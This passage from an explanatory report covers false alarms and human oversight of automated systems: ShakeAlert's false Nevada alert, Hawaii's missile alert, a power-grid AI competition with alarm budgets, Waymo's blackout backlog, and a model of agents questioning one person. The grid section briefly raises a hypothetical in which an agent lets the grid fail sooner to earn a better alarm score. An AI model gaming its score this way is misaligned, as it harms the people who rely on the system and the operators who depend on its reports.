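rounded up. To reach odds of 1 to 10, the evidence has to multiply the starting odds by 100. Six observations multiply them by 64 and seven by 128, so the report needs seven. Odds of 10 to 1 require a factor of 10,000. Thirteen observations give 8,192 and 14 give 16,384, so that report needs 14.

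Suppose a system receives one observation each second, and harm follows 20 seconds after it starts observing. The operator has 13 seconds to act if the system reports when the odds of a real threat reach 1 to 10, but only six if it waits until they reach 10 to 1. An operator who needs ten seconds can use only the early report, which will be wrong almost nine times in ten.

The system can send a provisional notice after seven observations, confirm it after 14, and cancel it if later observations contradict it. If each contrary observation halves the odds, four of them lower the odds from about 1:8 to about 1:125, so the system could cancel the notice within four seconds.

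Most provisional notices would be cancelled, so the response to one, like the response to an amber warning, should be easy to undo. Minson and colleagues give the example of a train operator who slows the trains in case an earthquake grows and resumes normal speed if it doesn't.

The recipient also has to know which earlier notice a message confirms or cancels. ShakeAlert gives each event an identifier and, according to USGS's *ShakeAlert TE Start up Guide* (2025), labels the first message "New" and later ones "Update". A provisional notice should also include the expected time of the next message. Otherwise an operator who hears nothing more can't tell whether the system is still collecting evidence or a cancellation was lost.

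For the first five seconds, ShakeAlert alerts only people within 100 kilometres, then uses its latest estimate to decide whether to alert people farther away. People near the source need the alert immediately, but S-waves take almost 30 seconds to travel 100 kilometres, so people beyond that distance lose less by waiting.

### The Nevada earthquake that did not happen

On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert Message Summary* (2025) lists the first message at 8:07 a.m. local time, although the agency's public statement gave 8:06. Phones nearly 200 miles (320 kilometres) away in the San Francisco Bay Area received the warning.

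USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) traces the alert to false readings from five stations. Faulty communications between Reno and the processing centres produced three of these readings. The fourth station had a faulty seismometer, and the fifth, in a built-up area, picked up local noise. USGS calls this analysis preliminary and acknowledges that its safeguards were insufficient. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, adds that a faulty power system at one station contributed, and that ShakeAlert should have discarded the bad data.

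Requiring four stations protects well against independent faults. If each station has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a false reading at any moment, four given stations would all do so by chance about once in a trillion moments. But if a single fault with the same 1 in 1,000 chance can corrupt three of them at once, only one more false reading is needed, and the chance rises to about one in a million. Similarly, seven observations that pass through one broken link may be no better evidence than a single observation.

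Waiting did not help either. ShakeAlert estimated magnitude 5.9 in both its first message and its last, and no evidence against that estimate arrived during the five-second pause. Waiting improves a report only if new and independent information arrives in the meantime.

USGS has staff on watch at all hours, but an earthquake leaves them no time to approve an alert before it goes out. They checked the data after this alert was sent and had the event removed from the agency's website, according to Fox 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025). News reports say the withdrawal came within minutes, but USGS did not announce on X that the alerts were cancelled until 8:45, about 38 minutes after the first message, according to SFist's *That 5.9M Earthquake Warning Out of Nevada* (2025).

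By then, people near the supposed epicentre probably knew the alert was wrong. ShakeAlert had predicted moderate shaking in Carson City about seven seconds after its message, so a minute without shaking was strong evidence of a mistake. Bay Area residents could not infer this from the lack of shaking, because they might not have felt even a real earthquake.

At least one television station, KTVU, reported the earthquake as real, according to KQED's *False Earthquake Alert Likely Triggered by 'Something Out in the Field'*. Lyon County, Nevada, asked residents not to call the emergency number, according to 2 News Nevada (2025). Five members of Congress demanded an explanation. ShakeAlert's operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations, which made a repeat less likely but may also have slowed detection of a real earthquake there.

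False detections continued in March 2026, when the USGS detection system reported several non-existent earthquakes in northern California with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8 (SFist, *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out*, 2026). The reports set off no loud phone alarms, and all the magnitudes were below the thresholds for public alerts.

### Why Hawaii's correction took 38 minutes

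On 13 January 2018 an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency sent phones and broadcasters a warning that a ballistic missile was heading for the islands. The agency was holding a drill at a change of shift, and the employee believed the attack was real. The Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, found that the warning went out at 8:07 and that the agency confirmed within about three minutes that there was no missile. Phones received a correction 38 minutes after the alert, at 8:45.

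Staff cancelled the alert at 8:12. This stopped the system from sending it to more phones, but people who had already received it got no new message. The agency had no prepared message for a false alarm and no procedure for issuing one. It posted a correction on social media at 8:20, asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency which type of message it could use, and then had to write the message.

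The delay did more harm than a similar delay after an earthquake alert would have. A missile takes many minutes to arrive, so people in Hawaii could not assume they were safe after a minute passed quietly. They stayed in shelters, left their cars or said goodbye to their families while the agency already knew the alert was false.

Hawaii's agency later required two people to send an alert and prepared a correction in advance. A second person may catch a mistaken alert before it goes out, but the prepared correction would help even when both people are wrong. An automated system also needs a cancellation prepared in advance. It should go to everyone who received the alert, through the same channel, and the system's operators should test it as carefully as the alert.

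### Whether false alerts cost trust

Nobody has shown how false earthquake alerts affect people's response to the next one. McGuire (2025), in *Shakealert Version 3, Current Status and Future Possibilities*, describes research on the negative outcomes of alerting as limited. Part of the difficulty is that there are few cases to study. KQED reports that the Nevada alert was ShakeAlert's first for an event that was not an earthquake, while MyShake counted more than 170 alerts for real earthquakes since 2019.

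Much more often, people receive an alert for a real earthquake but feel little or no shaking. After an earthquake near Mendocino in June 2026, MyShake alone delivered about 597,000 alerts, many of them to people who felt minimal shaking (ABC7 News, *Why Bay Area residents received alerts for Mendocino quake*). *How low should we alert?* (Saunders, Minson and Baltay Sundstrom, 2022) calls alerts like these precautionary. It favours thresholds that keep most of them to areas where people will probably feel at least some shaking, so that recipients would have a sign that the system had detected something real.

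Tornado warnings are more frequent than earthquake warnings, so they provide more evidence about the effects of false alarms. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied US tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. This fits the laboratory finding that false alarms make people less willing to respond, but areas with many false warnings may also differ in ways the economists could not measure.

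Minson and colleagues suggest that unnecessary earthquake alerts might even help by giving people practice in taking cover, but they did not test this. The idea is plausible for an alert that sends people under a desk for a few seconds, but less so for one that wakes them at night. Researchers could test it after the next real earthquake by comparing how many people took cover among those who had received the false Nevada alert and those who had not.

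## A power-grid competition in which AI agents had to warn before they failed

In February 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747 was flying northwest of San Francisco when its outer right engine slowly lost power. This would have made the aircraft swing to the right, but the autopilot compensated until it reached its limit. By then the crew had no time to find the cause. The aircraft rolled and dived 31,500 feet (9,600 metres) before they regained control, and it was badly damaged.

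In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman used this accident to argue that when automation silently compensates for a growing fault, operators don't see the fault until the automation can no longer correct for it. He asked readers to imagine that the captain had handed control to the first officer instead of the autopilot. The first officer would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the crew would have started looking for the reason.

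Such a remark can help even when the person making it has no explanation. Norman describes a three-engine airliner whose second officer noticed fuel disappearing from a tank that was not supposed to be supplying any engine. He told the captain, who sent him to look at the wing from the cabin, and he saw fuel streaming off it. Meanwhile the captain saw that the control wheel was turned to the right, because the autopilot had been correcting for a weight difference of about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms).

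The turned wheel had been in front of the pilots all along. When Norman took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, the second officer also missed it, although he had read the incident report.

Norman blamed poor feedback rather than automation itself, and supported this with a crash that involved no automation. In 1979 the captain of a commuter aircraft became incapacitated, possibly by a heart attack, while landing on Cape Cod, Massachusetts. The first officer called out that they were too low and got no answer. He did not realise that anything was wrong, because the captain hardly ever answered.

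Norman thought any competent programmer could make an autopilot report one known symptom, such as a growing correction. The alarm that would expose Bainbridge's hidden leak also reports one known symptom, a valve in an unusual position. It was harder to build a system that could recognise an unfamiliar problem and mention it without becoming a nuisance. Such a system would have to monitor its own ability to cope, and in 1989 nobody knew how to build one.

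### The grid, the opponent and the alarm

A 2021 competition gave AI agents a narrower version of this task, which was to run a simulated power grid and warn a human operator when they were about to fail. It was part of the "Learning to run a power network" series, which RTE, the company that runs France's transmission grid, started in 2019. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning to run a power network with trust* that operators will remain in charge of real grids for the foreseeable future, so an imperfect agent is more useful if they know when to take over from it.

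The simulated grid had 36 substations. The organisers tested each agent on 24 separate weeks, divided into five-minute steps. If a line carried too much power for about 15 minutes, it disconnected and its load moved to other lines, as happened in Ohio in 2003. The agent failed the week as soon as any customer lost power.

To prevent this, an agent could switch lines on or off, rearrange the connections inside a substation, or change how much power stations produced. The first two kinds of action cost little, but there were more than 70,000 of them to choose from. An agent could simulate the immediate effect of an action before taking it, but it could not see future demand or future line failures.

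A separate program, called the opponent, caused those failures. About once a day, at random, it disconnected one of ten lines for two to eight hours. It tended to choose heavily loaded lines, which are also more likely to fail in real grids.

At any step an agent could also send an alarm naming one of three regions of the grid. The alarm affected only the agent's score, not the simulation, and no operator took over. Alarms counted for 30 per cent of the score and the cost of running the grid for 70 per cent.

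### The attention budget and the score

The organisers worried that agents would send too many alarms, which can make operators less willing to respond. So they gave each agent an attention budget. Each alarm uses 1 unit of the budget, which recovers by 1.5 units a day up to a maximum of 3. An agent with less than 1 unit left can't send an alarm.

An agent with a full budget can send three alarms in quick succession, but must then wait 16 hours for the next one. If it starts the week with a full budget, it can send at most 13 alarms that week.

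An alarm counts if it comes between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout, and the best time is 35 minutes before. The organisers reasoned that an operator needs more than 10 minutes to study the problem, and that a warning more than an hour ahead is too vague. If several alarms count, the agent gets the score of the best one. The agent loses 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm and gains 100 for a week without a blackout.

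The scores that Marot and colleagues published for valid alarms fit this formula:

*score = 100 × (1 − (d / 25)²) × r*

where *d* is the number of minutes between the alarm and the best time, and *r* is 1 for the right region and two-thirds for the wrong one.

In one January week, the winning agent kept the grid running until 95 minutes before the end. It sent an alarm 20 minutes before the blackout but named the wrong region. The alarm was 15 minutes from the best time, so *d / 25* is 0.6 and its square is 0.36. The score is 100 × (1 − 0.36) × ⅔, or 42.7, which matches the published table.

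The formula printed in the paper does not square the distance, and would give about 27. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022) repeated both the formula and the mismatched table in the journal version. The simulator's code, RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alarmReward*, uses the squared distance, which supports the table. By default, though, the code halves the score for a wrong region instead of reducing it by a third.

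| Alarm sent before the blackout | Right region | Wrong region |
|---|---|---|
| 35 minutes | 100 | 67 |
| 25 or 45 minutes | 84 | 56 |
| 20 or 50 minutes | 64 | 43 |
| 15 or 55 minutes | 36 | 24 |
| 10 minutes or less, or 60 minutes or more | −200 | −200 |

Squaring makes the score fall more slowly near the best time, but it still drops steeply at the edges. An alarm for the right region earns 236 points more if it comes 15 minutes ahead rather than 10. An operator's chances of saving the grid probably do not change that abruptly.

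A needless alarm doesn't lower an agent's score unless it leaves too little budget for a later alarm. An agent that sends ten false alarms and gets through the week without a blackout earns the same 100 alarm points as one that sends none, although real operators would regard the two agents very differently.

### Which failures the best agents predicted

The two best agents, entered under the names xd_silly and SupremaciaChina, each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four. The table shows how long before each blackout they sent their best alarm, with the alarm's score in brackets.

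| Simulated week | xd_silly | SupremaciaChina |
|---|---|---|
| December, first | 10 minutes (−200) | 10 minutes (−200) |
| December, second | 45 minutes (56) | 40 minutes (64) |
| January, first | 20 minutes (43) | 75 minutes (−200) |
| January, second | 35 minutes (67) | 45 minutes (56) |
| February | 10 minutes (−200) | 15 minutes (24) |
| March | No blackout | 10 minutes (−200) |
| June | 35 minutes (100) | No blackout |
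| November, first | 40 minutes (64) | 10 minutes (−200) |
| November, second | 10 minutes (−200) | 20 minutes (43) |

Six of the seven invalid alarms came too late, each exactly 10 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues found that this often happened just after the opponent disconnected a high-voltage line. The agents reacted to the loss, but the grid collapsed too soon for the warning to count. To warn in time, an agent would have had to work out beforehand that it could not cope with losing that line.

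In the February week, both agents sent their alarm 100 minutes after the start. The winner's grid failed 10 minutes later, which lost it 200 points, while the runner-up's failed 15 minutes later, which earned it 24. The time an operator gets depends on both how early the agent sends the alarm and how long it can keep the grid running afterward. An agent that expects to fail could therefore choose actions that delay the blackout, even if they are expensive.

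The remaining invalid alarm was sent too early. In the first January week, the runner-up sent its last alarm 75 minutes before the blackout, then ran out of budget and could not send another. It made a long series of changes to the grid, apparently without a plan. The winner got through the same crisis with four actions and still had enough budget to send an alarm when it failed more than four days later.

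The difference fits how the agents worked. The winner used a neural network, a program trained on examples, to predict how each action would affect the lines. It searched for sequences of up to four actions, simulated the most promising ones, and sent an alarm only if none of them would relieve an existing overload. The runner-up used rules and simulation to choose one action at a time from a list. Its alarm rules responded quickly to overloads. It also had a trained model that estimated whether an alarm was appropriate, but this improved its alarm score by only a few points in tests.

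The winner sent an average of 0.63 alarms a day and the runner-up 0.78, about half the rate the budget could sustain. But crises produce several alarms close together. The runner-up's remaining budget was below 1 for 10 per cent of the time, compared with 1.5 per cent for the winner.

Some of the well-timed alarms are weaker evidence of foresight than they look. In the second December and second January weeks, both agents sent their last alarms 35 to 45 minutes before the blackout. Marot and colleagues point out that both had run out of budget and would probably have sent another alarm if they could, so the good timing was luck.

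The agents were poor at identifying where the trouble would start. Judging from the scores, only one of the nine valid alarms, in the June week, earned full credit for the region. RTE's code also gives less than full credit to an alarm that names more than one region, so some of the other eight may have been too broad rather than wrong. A random choice among the three regions would be right about a third of the time, but nine alarms are too few to show that the agents did worse than chance. The one-third reduction for a wrong region seems mild, since the error could send an operator to the wrong part of the grid when time is short.

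Scoring a prediction of failure can also create a bad incentive. An agent that sent an alarm 35 minutes ago, and predicts it will fail before the week ends, could score higher by letting the grid fail now than by keeping it running for another half hour. Marot and colleagues looked for this behavior in the failed weeks and found no sign of it.

### Why better agents need better alarms

Marot and colleagues also tested two other agents with a simple rule that sent an alarm whenever at least one line was disconnected and another was overloaded. One agent never took any action, and the other used extensive simulation to choose good actions. Neither completed any of the 24 month-long scenarios, so every scenario ended in a failure that called for an alarm. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 scenarios with the passive agent but only 10 with the capable one.

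An overload after a line failure almost guarantees a blackout if nobody acts. A capable agent can often fix the overload, which usually makes the same alarm unnecessary. Suppose the rule sends alarms in 20 dangerous situations. With the passive agent, all 20 may end in a blackout. If the capable agent resolves 18, those 18 alarms are false and may have used up the budget before the other two situations arise. The remaining blackouts also tend to have more complicated causes, which a simple rule is less likely to recognise.

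A second rule added a forecast. It simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, and sent an alarm if any of these losses would cause a serious overload and there had been no recent alarm. Successful alarms rose from 14 to 21 with the passive agent, but only from 10 to 13 with the capable one. The gap between the agents in the first test was small enough to be chance, but the larger gap in the second is harder to attribute to chance.

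The forecast still described what would happen to the grid if the agent did not respond. A better alarm would simulate the loss of a line, let the agent respond, and warn the operator if that failed. This takes more computing, because the alarm has to run the agent's whole decision process for every line that might fail. It also depends on an accurate simulator. If the agent fails because its model of the grid is wrong, a forecast based on the same model will probably be wrong too.

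*Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) reports that the third-placed agent chose its actions by searching a tree of possible futures, and used the same search to spot critical situations early. It finished just behind the runner-up on alarms, so looking ahead was not enough to solve the problem.

### An operator made of three numbers

No real operators took part in the competition. The simulated operator was a budget with a maximum size, an amount deducted for each alarm and a rate of recovery. Marot and colleagues present no measurements of people to support the values they chose. They call 35 minutes the best warning time but say future competitions might adjust it.

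The budget was also simpler than the idea behind it. Marot and colleagues argue that a relevant warning should strengthen an operator's relationship with an agent and an irrelevant one should weaken it. In the competition, every alarm deducted 1 from the budget, whether it was correct or false and whether it came on a quiet night or during a crisis. The budget also did not account for other demands on the operator. Real control rooms have many sources of alarms, and several systems may need the same person at once, as when Waymo's cars queued for human help during the San Francisco blackout of 2025.

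A designer could apply the limit to doubtful warnings and exempt those about an imminent blackout, so that it doesn't block an important alarm. Agents might then label too many warnings as urgent, so the designer would also have to check how often the urgent ones were right.

Marot and colleagues concluded from the results that the competition gave entrants enough incentive to work on alarms. The ranking is weak evidence for this. The top five agents ranked in the same order on running the grid as on alarms, so the alarm score did not change their positions. The alarm score also partly measured how well agents ran the grid, because they earned full alarm points for every week without a blackout.

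### Later competitions

The 2022 edition focused on renewable energy, but warnings returned in 2023 in a different form. Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024), a white paper by a company that entered, explains that agents had to send an alert in advance if they might be unable to handle a line failure in the next hour. This addressed the main weakness of 2021, when agents had often waited for a line to fail and then warned too late.

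RTE's *Source code for grid2op.Reward.alertReward* gives default rewards for these alerts. After each attack on a line, the agent receives:

| | Agent sent an alert before the attack | Agent sent no alert |
|---|---|---|
| Blackout within an hour | +2 | −10 |
| No blackout within an hour | −1 | +1 |

Under this reward, a false alert earns 2 points less than correct silence, and a miss earns 12 points less than a correct alert. By the formula *F / (F + M)*, an agent should send an alert when the chance that it could not cope exceeds 2 / (2 + 12), or about 14 per cent. Unlike the attention budget, the reward deducts points for every needless alert but never prevents an agent from sending one. However, it deducts no more for the tenth false alert of the day than for the first, and its values still rest on assumptions about how much harm each kind of mistake does.

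The alert score affected the leaderboard ranking. Artelys came first overall with 61 points for alerts, while the agents in second and third place had 49 and 47. The second-place agent scored higher than Artelys both for running the grid and for using renewable energy. However, Van der Sar and colleagues list Artelys second in the 2023 competition, so the prize may have depended on more than this leaderboard.

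Artelys described its agent as a trustworthy assistant that warns operators before it fails. But the company acknowledged that designing an interface for operators was probably the most important work left, and that the agents had not yet been proven on real grids.

### Grid assistants and the people who use them

The AI assistants used in control rooms have a more limited role than the agents in the competition. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, one of the first AI-based decision aids in a grid control room. It offers operators several plans for relieving overloaded lines. The operators remain in full control, which avoids a sudden handover from the AI. A poor plan can still mislead them, so they need a confidence estimate for each one.

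Researchers have begun to study such tools with their users. In *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025) examined a tool for managing overloaded lines. Their team included staff of TenneT, the Dutch grid operator. Operators may ignore a tool they find confusing or tiring. But they can also like a tool and still be unable to take over in time when it fails, so its warnings need to be tested separately.

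AI4REALNET, a European research project that includes RTE and TenneT, has prepared a broader evaluation. CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, lists 62 performance measures, 12 scenarios, and procedures for measuring trust and workload. In February 2026 the project was still testing its software and planned to bring the components together at RTE in April (AI4REALNET, 2026). The project has also led to AINETUS, an open-source assistant that, according to LF Energy, includes estimates of uncertainty in its recommendations. It uses the same simulator as the competitions, so researchers could test operators and agents on the same scenarios.

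Other groups are adding language models. EPRI (2026), an American research institute for the electricity industry, presented an early version of aLLarMa in April 2026. It shows a diagram and a table with a written explanation, and could also help train new operators. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (2026) proposes agents that run grid simulations on request and summarise the results. The paper outlines a way to evaluate these agents but lists usability and trust among the open problems.

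Researchers could test the competition's assumptions directly by putting trained operators in a simulator while an agent runs the grid. They could vary how long before a blackout the agent raises its alarm (15, 35 or 60 minutes), whether the alarm names the right region, and how many false alarms the operators have already had that day. Unlike in the competition, the operators would then take over, and researchers would mainly measure how many blackouts they prevented.

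## Waymo's queue of questions in the San Francisco blackout, 2025

When a Waymo robotaxi's software is unsure what to do, it sends a question to a remote worker, who advises the car without steering it. Waymo's staff can fall behind, unlike the simulated operator in the power-grid competition, whose attention budget recovered at a fixed rate. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. So many cars sent questions that some stood in the road waiting for replies, and stopped cars blocked buses, firefighters and an ambulance.

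### How the queue formed

A Waymo car treats a traffic light without power as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes it also sends a request to confirm that it should go. *Autonomously navigating the real world*, Waymo's statement from three days after the blackout, says that the company introduced these requests as a precaution in its early days and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the blackout, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

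In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) added that a car waits until somebody answers its request. Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car needing outside help. In over 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the filing does not give the number of requests the cars sent or how long they waited for answers.

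SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. That seems to be the number of stops rather than cars, since the average car in the area made about two such stops.

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's account of events, including on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. The table combines it with Waymo's filing and two news reports. Smart Cities Dive gives the electricity company's time for the start of the outage, and Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the mayor's text message.

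| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first traffic lights go dark, according to Waymo |
| 13:09 | The electricity company records the start of a significant outage |
| 14:20 | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own buildings have lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise well above normal and answers slow down |
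| 17:14 | An ambulance sets out, meets a stopped Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
| 17:43 | Dispatchers phone Waymo about a car blocking Grant Avenue, near a fire |
| 17:46 | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a fire engine blocked on Grant Avenue |
| 17:53 | A dispatcher is still on hold about the Grant Avenue car |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends its service |
| 18:00–20:00 | Reports of Waymo cars causing problems reach their peak |

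Reports probably peaked after the suspension partly because cars that had stopped taking passengers still had to reach a depot or a parking space, sometimes by crossing more intersections with dark signals. People may also have reported cars that had been stuck for some time.

Waymo's hotline for police, firefighters and dispatchers failed during the same hours. Dispatchers made 31 calls between about 15:00 and 20:00, totalling 2 hours and 36 minutes, and spent most of that time on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo cars blocked public transport in seven of these incidents, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. The city believes the true number of incidents was higher because its staff had more urgent work than keeping records, but it acknowledges that it can't easily separate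 the effects of the cars from those of the blackout.

The backlog can't explain all of the problems. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble with dark signals before about 17:00, but one was in the firefighters' way at 14:20, and dispatchers began phoning the hotline around 15:00. The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, when dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

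### Waymo's changes and its critics

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and said the company should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. By Waymo's timeline, that would have been almost an hour before it did. Koopman also asked what would have happened in an earthquake, when thousands of stopped cars could block the roads.

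Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote staff for such failures. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that she and Koopman argue that companies should have to meet extra permit conditions as their fleets grow. San Francisco has similarly asked for emergency plans that match the size of the fleet, with joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the state regulator that the event raised no safety issues that its new rules needed to address.

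A sudden rise in questions about dark signals now triggers an internal alert at Waymo, and the company can mark a region as having no power so that cars there ask less often. At a city hearing on 2 March 2026, its representatives apologised and described better training for hotline staff and a system for prioritising problems. They would not say how long stopped cars had blocked traffic or how many extra staff the company had hired for surges. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for some 3,000 cars.

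California adopted new rules in April 2026. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, companies must respond to emergency workers' hotline calls within 30 seconds, and local officials can electronically order cars to leave an area. The time limit doesn't cover questions that cars send to remote staff, and answering a call quickly helps little if nobody can move the car.

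On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display, and some ran out of power (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The mayor wrote to the state that manual overrides for emergency workers had reportedly failed (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). The causes were heavy traffic and flat batteries rather than dark traffic signals, so the episode doesn't show whether the changes made after the blackout work. Later that month, a federal lawmaker proposed national standards to keep robotaxis out of emergency workers' way (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026). In August, the state let Waymo expand to the rest of the Bay Area (Maxwell, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*, 2026).

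### Why the questions came all at once

A company can manage with few remote staff as long as its cars need help at different times. Suppose 2,400 cars each ask one question every five hours on average, or eight questions a minute in total, and the staff can answer ten a minute. About once an hour, 15 or more questions will arrive in the same minute by chance, but the staff will soon catch up.

A blackout gives hundreds of cars the same reason to ask. Suppose 700 of them are in the dark area, each reaches a dark signal every five minutes, and each asks for confirmation at one signal in 20. The cars are confident 95 per cent of the time, yet they add seven requests a minute, for a total of 15. The queue then grows according to

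*requests waiting = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes*

After 20 minutes, (15 − 10) × 20 = 100 requests are waiting. If the staff answer them in order, the last one waits 10 minutes.

Delays continue after the surge ends. If 100 requests are waiting and staff can answer ten a minute, they need 50 minutes to clear the queue even if new requests fall back to the usual eight a minute. The printer at Three Mile Island also fell behind because alarms arrived faster than it could print them, but late alarms did not cause more alarms, whereas a waiting car can block others. If every ten waiting cars lead to one more request a minute, a queue of 100 adds ten, bringing the total to 18 a minute. The queue then keeps growing even after the power returns.

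Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures of the blackout. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he suggests that companies may need to free particular cars first, which is difficult if their systems treat each car as independent. He also speculates that poor methods of sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would.

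The same event can also cut the cars off from the staff. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out mobile phone networks. Waymo blames the backlog rather than lost connections, but extra staff couldn't help a car that can't reach them.

### A model of agents that share one person

People who run several AI agents at once face a smaller version of Waymo's problem. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, October 2026) models a group of agents that share one person. Each agent has a task that lacks one piece of information, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search its records for the answer or carry on with work that does not depend on it. It can also send the person a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.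 A central controller makes all the decisions and tries to minimise the combined burden of delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

Searching becomes less worthwhile each time it fails. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search succeeds with a probability of 30 per cent, the second with 21 per cent and the fifth with 4 per cent. An agent that has already asked should search again while it waits if

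*chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of a search*

An agent can benefit from asking sooner if it has other work to do while it waits for the answer. Otherwise, it may do better to search first, since asking would leave it idle. A robotaxi could apply this by asking about a dark traffic signal while still driving towards it.

Wang and colleagues prove that when a person answers whichever agent's question has the highest priority score, no score based only on an agent's own situation is always optimal. In their example, the person is always available and one search of the records shows whether they contain the answer. Task A is the most urgent, and its agent has a 75 per cent chance of finding the answer by searching. Task B is less urgent, and its agent has a 10 per cent chance. Task C is the least urgent, and its agent can only ask the person.

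| Tasks waiting | Total cost if the person answers A first | Total cost if the person answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With two tasks, A and B, the person should answer A first, because it is urgent and B can wait. When C joins the queue, answering A first will probably leave both B and C needing the person. If the person answers B first instead, A will probably resolve without help, and the person can turn to C. A and B have not changed, so their scores would stay the same, and any fixed ranking must put them in the wrong order in one of the two cases.

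The model also lets an agent withdraw a question if it finds the answer first. This reduces the downside of asking early, since the agent can keep searching. In one example, the option lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 because the agent finishes sooner. But it raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent, because the agent now asks immediately instead of searching first. Withdrawal can also shorten a long queue. If 30 of 100 waiting cars no longer need help, removing their questions saves up to three minutes for those behind them, at ten answers a minute.

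Finding the exact best plan for a large group of tasks takes too much computing, so Wang and colleagues propose a shortcut that adds up how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. In tests on 864 synthetic groups of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the optimum. Its cost was 18 per cent lower than with always asking about the most urgent task, 29 per cent lower than with searching once before asking, and 31 per cent lower than with asking in random order.

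Those three rules are crude, so the savings overstate the value of coordination. A policy that planned each task carefully but ignored the others cost only about 1 per cent more than the shortcut. The gap grew with the number of tasks, and the shortcut saved 12 per cent when there were 48. In a further test, AI agents chose suppliers while a script played the person. Coordination saved 11 per cent when the person was rarely available and searching was expensive, but little or nothing otherwise. The 11 per cent is an average over ten groups whose results varied widely.

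### The model's assumptions in a crisis

Wang and colleagues assume that the agents' searches succeed or fail independently. Suppose 20 cars each have an even chance of resolving their uncertainty without help. If the chances are independent, about ten cars will ask for help, and more than 15 will ask less than 1 per cent of the time. If every car's success depends on the same thing, such as whether the cars have a current map of the blackout, either none will ask or all 20 will. The average is still ten, but staff who can handle 15 questions will be overwhelmed half the time. The model also leaves out the possibility that one answer may serve many agents when their uncertainty has a shared cause.

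The model assumes that every answer is correct, but a remote worker who is hurrying through a queue and sees an intersection only through a car's cameras can make mistakes. It also assumes that the person's availability in each period is random and independent of the last, though staff who are busy one minute in a crisis will probably be busy the next. The set of tasks is fixed at the start, while a blackout keeps producing new questions. The penalty for a delay is also constant, but a stopped car does far more harm once an ambulance is behind it.

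The exact savings therefore don't carry over to a blackout. The finding that a question's priority depends on what else is waiting still applies, and the case for it is even stronger in a blackout because some cars are blocking others. Another gap, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge, is that their agents never act on a guess. Going ahead without an answer is one of the main options for a car at a dark signal.

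### Fixed triggers for contacting a person

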